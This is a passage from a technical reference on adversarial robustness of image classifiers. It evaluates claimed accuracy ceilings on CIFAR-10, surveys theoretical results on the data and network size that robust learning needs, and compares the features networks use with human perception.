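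For CIFAR-10 the bound is uninformative. Yang and colleagues report that such estimates are zero at typical budgets, and Prescott and colleagues report that the one for ℓ∞ attacks is close to zero. The measured distances give reason to expect this, since an optimal transport plan cannot pair any images if no cat is within 16 levels of a dog. The bound also has the same weakness as those distances. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Bhagoji and colleagues measure the transport cost between samples without establishing how it relates to the cost between the underlying distributions.

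Transport bounds apply to the error rate, but researchers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) gives bounds for cross-entropy and other losses. These could eventually help check scaling laws, whose fitted floor is a loss. But a bound computed from a sample would still miss any overlap that the sample doesn't contain.

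### A proposed cap of 67% at a quarter of the budget

Zhang and Sun (2024) are far more pessimistic, calculating in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard budget. They start from Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because classes overlap. If a blurry thumbnail has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

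Existing networks provide a test of this cap. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make every change that an attacker with 2/255 can, so a network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the record WideResNet scores 73.71% and the best vision transformer scores 74.97%. If the cap is right, AutoAttack must have missed a successful attack on more than 6% of all test images for the first network and more than 7% for the second.

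That is possible in principle, because attacks give only upper estimates of robustness, but the cap is almost certainly too low. When other researchers retested a similar WideResNet with a wider range of attacks, its score fell by just 0.1 points. A network that withstands perturbations of 8/255 on three quarters of images should also withstand 2/255 on many more, which would make the conflict larger.

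Zhang and Sun derive their cap from only the data and the perturbation budget, and they present it as independent of any specific classifier. The derivation doesn't involve verifiers, so the word "certified" doesn't resolve the conflict. They checked the cap by confirming that it was higher than the certified accuracy of existing networks, which had reached 62.84% by 2023, but any cap above 62.84% would have passed this check.

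Their estimates of ordinary Bayes error are also too high. They range from 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Even a Bayes error of 3.1% would limit clean accuracy to 96.9%, but the best CIFAR-10 networks exceed 99%.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Zhang and Sun begin by blurring the data, replacing each image with a random picture from within its budget, which mixes the classes near any boundary. This step alone limits robust accuracy to the best possible accuracy on the blurred data, because a classifier that is right about every picture within the budget is also right about a random one. For an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, which limits robust accuracy to 90.76%.

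Next they label every point of the blurred data with its most likely class, and count a blurred point as a failure if a point with a different label is within the budget. This requires the classifier to be robust around the randomly altered copies, even though only the original images need protection. In effect, the budget is applied twice, first by the blurring and then by the attacker.

The error shows up in a one-pixel version of the grey squares. If dark pictures are at 120, light ones are at 140 and the budget is 8 levels, a dividing line at 130 is perfectly robust. Blurring spreads copies of the dark pictures evenly from 112 to 128 and copies of the light ones from 132 to 148. Dark copies above 124 are within 8 levels of a light copy, and light copies below 136 are within 8 levels of a dark one. These are a quarter of all copies, so the formula caps robust accuracy at 75% when the true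 maximum is 100%. The formula allows 100% only when the classes are at least three budgets apart, although perfect robustness is possible when they are two budgets apart.

The mistake seems to come from treating a worst case as an average. Zhang and Sun correctly begin with a score that gives credit for an image only if the classifier is right about its entire neighbourhood, which they write as the average correctness over the neighbourhood, rounded down to 0 or 1. They then rearrange the expression using rules that hold for averages but not for rounded-down averages, and conclude that a robust classifier should be fitted to the blurred data. That is the right target for a classifier facing random noise, but not for one facing an attacker who picks the worst change.

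The result for CIFAR-10 also depends on the density of each class in 3,072 dimensions, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every image of a class and adds them together. The estimated overlap between classes then depends on the width of the bumps. The paper includes a theorem that Bayes error is zero unless the same picture occurs with two different labels, and the closest differently labelled training images are 54 levels apart. Any overlap in the estimated densities therefore comes from the smoothing.

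There may be no reasonable width for bell-shaped bumps on raw pixel values. If two thumbnails typically differ by 50 levels per value, their bumps overlap enough to cause a 1% error only when each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 2.3 times the full range from black to white. Bumps that wide mostly describe random static, and much narrower ones would barely overlap.

Zhang and Sun reply to the argument from separation that photographs lose information, so the back of a dog can look just like a cat, and that people in CIFAR-10H disagreed about more than a third of the images. Some overlap is plausible, but an image counts toward that third if even one person gave a different answer, and for most images the disagreement is slight. The benchmark also scores answers against a single official label, which the best networks predict for 99.5% of clean test images. Overlap between identical-looking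 pictures can therefore lower the best possible accuracy by only about half a point. A larger loss would require distinct photographs that are within 16 levels of each other and have different labels, and Yang and colleagues found no such pair among the training images or between the training and test sets.

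## Theorems on the cost of learning a robust classifier

Even if a perfectly robust CIFAR-10 classifier exists, someone has to find it with limited training images, network size and computation. Theorists have calculated how much of these resources robust learning requires in artificial tasks that are simple enough to analyse exactly. The requirements range from modest to enormous. In one task, robustness also conflicts with clean accuracy however many resources are available.

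### How many examples robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a problem with two classes of images, where each image is a list of d numbers. Images of one class scatter around a centre θ and images of the other around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

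They set the noise low enough that one example is sufficient for ordinary classification. The learner keeps that example as a template and checks whether a new image correlates with it positively or negatively. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε, the number of examples n that the learner needs lies between two bounds:

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

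Here c and c' are constants. With the number on the right, averaging the examples gives 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than the number on the left, every learning algorithm fails on about half of all images.

For example, let d be 3,072, let every number in θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 4.5. A template made from one example labels about 99.6% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy is about 1% if an attacker can change every number by 0.5. Averaging 11 examples raises robust accuracy to 99%. For ImageNet-sized images, which have 150,528 numbers, and with enough extra noise to keep the ordinary task about equally hard, the learner needs 41 examples to reach the same robust accuracy.

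Noise in the template causes the difference. In ordinary classification, the template's random errors mostly cancel out when the learner adds up thousands of numbers. An attacker chooses the direction of each change separately and can exploit every erroneous weight, so the errors add up. Averaging more examples makes these errors smaller.

The proof of the lower bound shows when an attacker can make the two classes coincide. After n examples, the learner can describe each class only as a cloud around an estimated centre. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate is close to zero. If none of its coordinates exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can shift both clouds to the origin, where no rule can tell them apart. The bound is informative mainly in very high dimensions. At d = 3,072, with σ = 4.5 and ε = 0.5, it is too loose to rule out success with a single example.

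Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled almost all of its attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On a dataset of house numbers with over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. If every input value is exactly +1 or −1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough to learn a robust classifier. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and rounding their pixels let networks learn to classify them robustly from fewer examples. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

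The additional examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that one can check whether a network's answer stays the same under attack without knowing the correct label, so training on unlabelled images can improve this part of robustness. This probably helps explain why synthetic images have contributed so much to the CIFAR-10 record.

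### When robustness conflicts with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. Each input has one reliable feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one class and slightly below for the other. With 3,072 weak features and means of ±0.054, their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

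An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.108 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.054 to −0.054. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite class, while the reliable feature stays the same.

This swap limits every classifier. Let r be the accuracy of the reliable feature. Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is right, and b its error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. The total clean error is

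$$e = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Now suppose the attacker alters an input whose reliable feature is right. The result looks like a clean input of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier will choose that opposite class unless it makes a mistake, so it labels the attacked input correctly only with probability b. For inputs whose reliable feature is wrong, the same argument gives a probability of a. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

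$$r\,b + (1-r)\,a \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-r}\,e$$

where the last step holds because r is at least one half. When r is 95%, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy either, so no classifier, however it is trained, can exceed 95% under this attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches that limit.

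The conflict is specific to this distribution, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. It disappears if the reliable feature is always right, and it can't arise when the classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, as they are in the sampled CIFAR-10 images.

Much of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy first seen on CIFAR-10 has also proved avoidable. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training at 8/255 cut clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. The most robust vision transformer of 2025 has a clean accuracy of 95.8%, less than four points below the best ordinary network. Training that transformer for longer raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the shorter runs can't have reached an inherent trade-off.

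Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for simple Gaussian and binary data, more training examples can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary models. They also determine whether and when more data starts to narrow this gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also found that more data can either help or hurt a robust model's clean accuracy. Researchers running a small scaling experiment could therefore mistake a temporary widening of the gap for a permanent conflict between robustness and accuracy.

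In some tasks the conflict really is permanent. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analyses overlapping bell-shaped classes under ℓ2 attacks. For independent features, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so it relies heavily on features that are faint but consistent. The best robust classifier adds a constant τ, which grows with the attacker's budget, to every variance:

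$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

Suppose one feature has a mean of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean μ divided by its variance λ, which gives weights of 2 and 30. It is right on 99.98% of clean inputs, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 reduces that to 29%. The best robust classifier has weights of about 1.6 and 1.1, and is right on 98.6% of clean inputs and 94.5% of inputs under attack. More data can't raise the 94.5%, because no classifier can do better under this attack.

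Kumano's main result is that a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network used in language models, can learn this rule for tasks it has never seen. The transformer first trains adversarially on many related tasks, then receives a few clean, labelled examples of the new one. As in the model by Schmidt and colleagues, robust prediction needs about √d examples to come within a given distance of the best possible error, while ordinary prediction needs one. On photographs from the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial training raised a more standard transformer's robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered its clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

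Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) give a more hopeful result in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They compare the boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the best ordinary one, allowing both to have any shape. The distance between the two is at most proportional to the budget if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to the budget's square root if it has corners. In both cases, the loss of accuracy approaches zero as the budget does.

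Morris and colleagues say the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but the derivation above applies to any classifier. The two results are compatible because the newer one assumes smoothly varying data and includes a constant that depends on the distribution. That constant typically grows with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may be uninformative for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For finite datasets, the guarantee also requires a number of examples exponential in the dimension. One version requires roughly 10^9200 images at the same perturbation size.

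### Network size and the law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant L of a network measures how steeply its output f can change. It is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A network with a small L is robust if its outputs for different classes are well apart, because a small change to the image can't move the output far.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small network can't fit noisy data smoothly. Take n training images with d numbers each, scaled so that the whole space of images has a diameter of about 1. If a network with p parameters fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

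$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network with L near 1 therefore needs about n × d parameters, which is d times as many as it needs just to fit n labels.

The argument is simplest when the labels are coin flips. By concentration of measure, a function with a small L has nearly the same value on almost every input, so it can't be near +1 on one large group of images and near −1 on another. The chance that a given function fits all n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the labels.

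The right value of d for photographs is uncertain because they fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet, and give none for CIFAR-10. They warn that images confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions. This table shows n × d for CIFAR-10, using either the full 3,072 dimensions or 40 as an illustration:

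| Training images | Dimensions | Parameters for L near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | 3,072 | 154 million |
| 50,000 real | 40 | 2 million |
| 500 million synthetic | 3,072 | 1.5 trillion |
| 500 million synthetic | 40 | 20 billion |

The record WideResNet has 366 million parameters, enough for the real images but far too few for the synthetic ones. Synthetic data has raised the record in practice, even though this shortfall, taken literally, would mean that it made robustness harder to achieve.

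The law applies only to a network that memorises noise. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at random. A network can reproduce the wrong labels only if its output changes sharply around those images, which makes it fragile. A network that ignores the wrong labels can stay smooth with far fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could therefore avoid the law. The record network trained on more examples than it has parameters, so it probably couldn't have memorised most of the wrong labels in its training data.

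In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found signs of harmful memorisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks could fit the hardest training images only by memorising the labels, and robust accuracy on test images fell as they did so. Removing hard images from training made the networks more robust.

A network with an L near 1 is also much smoother than the benchmark requires. If distances are scaled so that the full cube of possible images has a diameter of 1, the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.009. If the network outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, any L below about 110 keeps every answer correct within that budget. At an L of about 110, and ignoring constants, the law requires no more than the roughly 500 million parameters that a network would need to fit 500 million arbitrary labels even without robustness.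 *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes a related restriction, that the concentration assumption strengthens the bound only while L is below about √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74. To keep answers correct under changes that large, L has to be below about 32, which requires about 1.5 billion parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with results from robust networks for handwritten digits, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law suggests between 1 and 10 million. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters. The same calculation for the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet-1K gives roughly 1 to 10 billion. The most robust network on that benchmark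 in 2024 had a billion parameters.

The law also assumes that the network's weights are limited in size. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can violate the law without this assumption, but they leave the two-layer case open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that case.

The results above concern fitting the training images smoothly, but being robust on new images can take a much larger network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some well-separated data, a network's robust accuracy on new images stays below 100% by a fixed amount unless its size is exponential in the dimension. This is true even for some data that a flat boundary classifies perfectly without an attack.

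Suppose an enormous number of points lie far apart on a flat surface, and we move each one very slightly up if it is a cat and down if it is a dog. The flat surface still separates them, but a robust boundary has to bulge around every point. High-dimensional space has room for exponentially many points like this, and a small network can't produce that many bulges in arbitrary places.

If the required number of parameters doubled with every dimension, 3,072 dimensions would require about 10^925 parameters, and 40 effective dimensions about a trillion. Li and colleagues prove that when the data have a lower effective dimension, the number grows exponentially only with that dimension. Their lower bound is for the worst case, though, and the boundary between real images of cats and dogs may be much more regular than one that bulges at random.

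### Tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that a shortage of data is often not the main obstacle to learning a robust classifier. Suppose one of 10^100 candidate classifiers is perfectly robust, and each training image eliminates every candidate that an attacker can fool on it. About 23,400 images are enough to eliminate, with 99% confidence, every candidate whose robust error is above 1%. The number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but nobody could test all 10^100 of them.

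They then constructed a task for which no algorithm in a large family can efficiently learn a robust classifier. The robust information lies along one hidden direction in a high-dimensional space, where the two classes occupy separate layers. In the other directions that could help to find it, both classes look like the same bell-shaped noise. The task also has a feature that is easy to learn but fragile, so a simple linear classifier does well on clean inputs.

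The proof covers algorithms that learn by querying averages over the data, each accurate to within a small error. Any such algorithm needs an exponential number of queries to learn a robust classifier for this task. Most neural network training resembles these algorithms, because a gradient is an average over training images. The proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm that uses individual examples in another way.

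The cipher example from the beginning of this reference closes that gap by relying on standard cryptographic assumptions. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* also proves a converse. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier that can't be learned efficiently would yield new cryptographic tools, such as one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It would be surprising if classifying photographs of cats and trucks yielded such a tool.

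Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, showed that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best solution in a form of adversarial linear regression, although one does in ordinary linear regression without noise. A robustness curve could therefore flatten because of the training schedule, even for a very simple model.

### Robust learning in the worst case

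Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory is the study of how many examples are enough to guarantee a classifier that compares well with a given family of classifiers, for any data distribution. The usual measure of the family's flexibility is its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, about v/q examples are enough for a robust error of q. Otherwise, about v/q² examples are enough to come within q of the lowest robust error in the family. These bounds hold for every kind of perturbation.

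This doesn't contradict the result of Schmidt and colleagues, because PAC theory compares ordinary and robust learning in their worst cases. Linear classifiers on inputs of 3,072 numbers have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so even ordinary learning can take thousands of examples in the worst case. The Gaussian task is unusual because ordinary learning takes only one. Robust learning takes 11 in the example above, which is still far fewer than the worst case.

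The simplest form of adversarial training doesn't achieve this guarantee, because choosing the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set can fail even when the family contains a perfect one. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train many such classifiers, each on about half the examples, chosen at random, and take a majority vote.

If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, each trained classifier is right about every perturbed version of the examples in its own subset, so only classifiers that didn't train on an example can get it wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri use this and count the possible patterns of mistakes to show that if the learner holds out each of m examples in turn, the vote is wrong on at most 60v of them.

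This guarantee cannot be achieved in practice for large neural networks. If the record WideResNet's VC dimension equals its 366 million parameters (it may well be larger), the bound drops below 1% error only with about 2 trillion images, and it is uninformative with 500 million. The method also has to find the network with the fewest robust errors on each subset, which nobody can do exactly, and it may need exponentially many of these searches. Hanneke and Shaeiri report a proof by Omar Montasser, also from 2026, that any method of this type needs exponentially many for some families of classifiers.

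### Slow growth or a true plateau

Of these results, only those where the attacker can make inputs from different classes look alike produce a plateau that better training cannot raise. The plateau is 95% in the task by Tsipras and colleagues and 94.5% in the two-feature example. A CIFAR-10 ceiling near 90% could have the same cause only if photographs of different classes come within 16 levels of each other much more often than the measured distances suggest.

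When a shortage of examples limits accuracy, adding more keeps raising it towards the best possible level. In Kumano's model, once the transformer has trained on enough tasks, the bound on its remaining avoidable error shrinks tenfold with every tenfold increase in examples. In the formula fitted to CIFAR-10, the same increase in images shrinks the data term by a factor of only 1.7. The Gaussian models therefore explain why robust training needs more data, but not why progress on CIFAR-10 is so slow.

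Exponential requirements for network size fit slow progress better. For example, if each extra point of robust accuracy required doubling the network's size, going from 75% to 90% would take a network about 33,000 times as large. Robust accuracy would look nearly flat over any range of sizes that researchers could test, although it would keep rising all the way to 100%.

Under the law of robustness, robustness could plateau if networks memorised label noise as they grew. L can then fall only if the number of parameters grows faster than the number of images. But according to the CIFAR-10 scaling formula, the best use of 10^30 FLOPs involves about 15 images per parameter, compared with 1.4 for the record network. This would make the lowest possible L about three times as high. Training methods that don't fit the noise would avoid this problem.

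Computational hardness would appear as a permanent plateau in any feasible experiment. But in the strongest known examples, efficient algorithms do no better than chance under attack, while CIFAR-10 networks already reach about 75% accuracy. A hidden pattern of this kind could therefore explain only some of the images on which networks still fail.

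## Comparisons of what networks and people recognise

Most of the attacked images that the record-holding network of 2024 got wrong still showed their original class, so a better network could have labelled them correctly. Researchers have looked for the cause of these failures by comparing the patterns that networks respond to with what people see.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace much of the problem to the data. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class but mean nothing to people. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

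They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a non-robust feature. To find out whether real images contain such features, they relabelled CIFAR-10:

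1. Choose a new class for each training image.
2. Alter the image, by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigns it to the new class.
3. Replace the image's label with the new class.
4. Train a fresh network on these images, then test it on the original test set with the correct labels.

Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet the fresh network reached 63.3% accuracy when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the real data and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every image took the label of the next class in the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned only from the visible content would call real cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The fresh network still scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real deer.

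Several research groups published responses to this work. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the groups that were sceptical at first replicated and extended the results. One group also constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, so non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples.

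If the patterns are real, collecting more photographs of the same kind won't stop networks from using them. The training method has to discourage their use, as adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the patterns from the data. They started from unrelated pictures and adjusted each one until an adversarially trained network represented it in the same way as a chosen training image. They then trained a network on the results in the ordinary way:

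| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2 budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real images | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered images | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, real images | 90.8% | 70.9% |

Filtering achieved less than a third of the gain from adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, and the filtered images gave only about 19%.

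They also question how real non-robust features are. They tried four training methods, three of which don't use labels (one fills in hidden patches of a picture, for example). With the least favourable method, images containing only non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that the original images gave, compared with 79% for robust features. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that mainly suit training with labels. However, networks trained without labels on filtered images were still fragile.

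### The range of images that a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. They study all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class c, which they call its perceptual manifold:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^{D} : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and D is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample this set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the probability of the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 90%. They collect up to a million samples and estimate the dimension of the set in two ways.

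The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary equally in every direction, it is 3,072.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is at most μ for a share 1 − μ^(−d) of the samples, so its median is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is astronomically large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

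| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none had been trained to reduce it. It also varied between classes. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes looked like the animals. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios were between about 1,400 and 3,000, and the samples looked like noise.

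Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do. Every photograph would then be close to the set for some wrong class. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

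$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and the second is any remaining distance to its edge in the other directions. In their example, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. Real networks showed the same trend. The squared distance from noise to the accepted set was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension and close to zero for those with the highest.

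### Whether robustness requires a lower dimension

Robustness does not always require this gap in dimension to close, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that it does. Robust accuracy depends only on how a classifier labels images close to photographs. Random static is typically about 21 away from a CIFAR-10 photograph in ℓ2 distance, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. A classifier could therefore label all static "cat" with full confidence and still be perfectly robust on photographs, even though the participation ratio of its cat images would be above 3,000.

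The toy model doesn't explain the failures of today's best networks either. It gives a distance of 21.7 for a set with 250 dimensions and 22.6 for one with 10, so closing the rest of the gap, from 250 dimensions to 10, would increase the distance by only 4%. Even the ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions is about 7 away, four times as far as the attacker can reach.

The dimension estimates also depend on where the search starts. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the study reports more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, and a million noise images of that size would give about 130,800. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the search stops almost where it began and the samples are still nearly pure noise. The search has to go further with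 a robust network, which makes the samples more alike. Dimension and distance are therefore partly measures of the same fragility, which makes their correlation with robustness less surprising.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise, which supports the distance results, but they didn't estimate the dimension from photographs.

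The 90% threshold is another complication. On CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, robust networks typically assign the correct label a probability of only 60% to 70%, so most of those images fall outside the set. Ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. Some of the apparent shrinkage may therefore reflect lower confidence. For CLIP, the researchers required a similarity score of 0.6 between image and caption, although photographs with short captions usually score about 0.3. The dimension was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of gibberish.

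The comparison estimates what people recognise from collections of photographs, without testing people. People can recognise a cat in many pictures that no camera would produce. Suppose a photograph is shrunk and surrounded by random static, and each pixel value in the photographs has a standard deviation of 64 levels. The participation ratio rises from 10 to about 50 if the photograph fills half of the picture, and to about 230 if it fills a quarter. People would still recognise the cat, at least at a higher resolution. The gap between people and the most robust networks could therefore be much smaller than 250 to 10. The evidence for a gap between people and ordinary networks is more convincing, because people don't see cats in static.

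### Scores for resemblance to human vision

If robustness depended on seeing as people do, the networks most like people should also be the most robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), tested this on 144 image networks. They used 105 benchmarks, some comparing networks with recordings from the visual cortex, some comparing them with people's behaviour, and some measuring performance on distorted or unusual images. They then ran AutoAttack on ImageNet pictures and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average benchmark scores explained:

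| ℓ∞ budget | Similarity to brain recordings | Similarity to behaviour | Performance on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1/255 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The relationship had almost vanished at the largest of these budgets, which is still only a quarter of the ImageNet standard. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, especially those that measure whether a network relies on an object's shape more than its texture. But 105 benchmarks at three budgets give 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so these findings need confirmation on other networks. The robust networks also had similar benchmark profiles. That could mean a particular kind of resemblance to human vision produces robustness, or just that adversarial training affects every network in similar ways.

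In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, people chose between the answers of two robust networks that disagreed. Every choice agreed with exactly one of the two, so the design guaranteed that the networks would match people's choices about half the time on average. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks and people therefore do differ in what they recognise, at least on images chosen to be difficult for robust networks.

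### Training networks to be more like people

Changing a network's training gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished networks. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues, 2025) examines harmonization, a method that trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people find useful. An earlier version, *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail. Volunteers had marked the important parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Harmonization adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's gradients, which show where small changes to the picture most affect its output, differ from the volunteers' markings.

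The 2023 study first tested 283 networks. It took larger perturbations to change the answers of more accurate networks (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). Harmonization improved both measures. A harmonized ResNet-50 withstood an average perturbation of 14.69 on the study's scale, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network's clean accuracy was 14% higher.

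These tolerance figures are probably too high, because the attack took only three steps. The most accurate ordinary network appeared to match adversarially trained ones, although ordinary networks usually score near zero under AutoAttack at the standard budget. Feng and colleagues also report that harmonization and adversarial training improve both measures, but that only harmonization preserves accuracy. A test with AutoAttack would show how much of harmonization's benefit remains against a strong attack.

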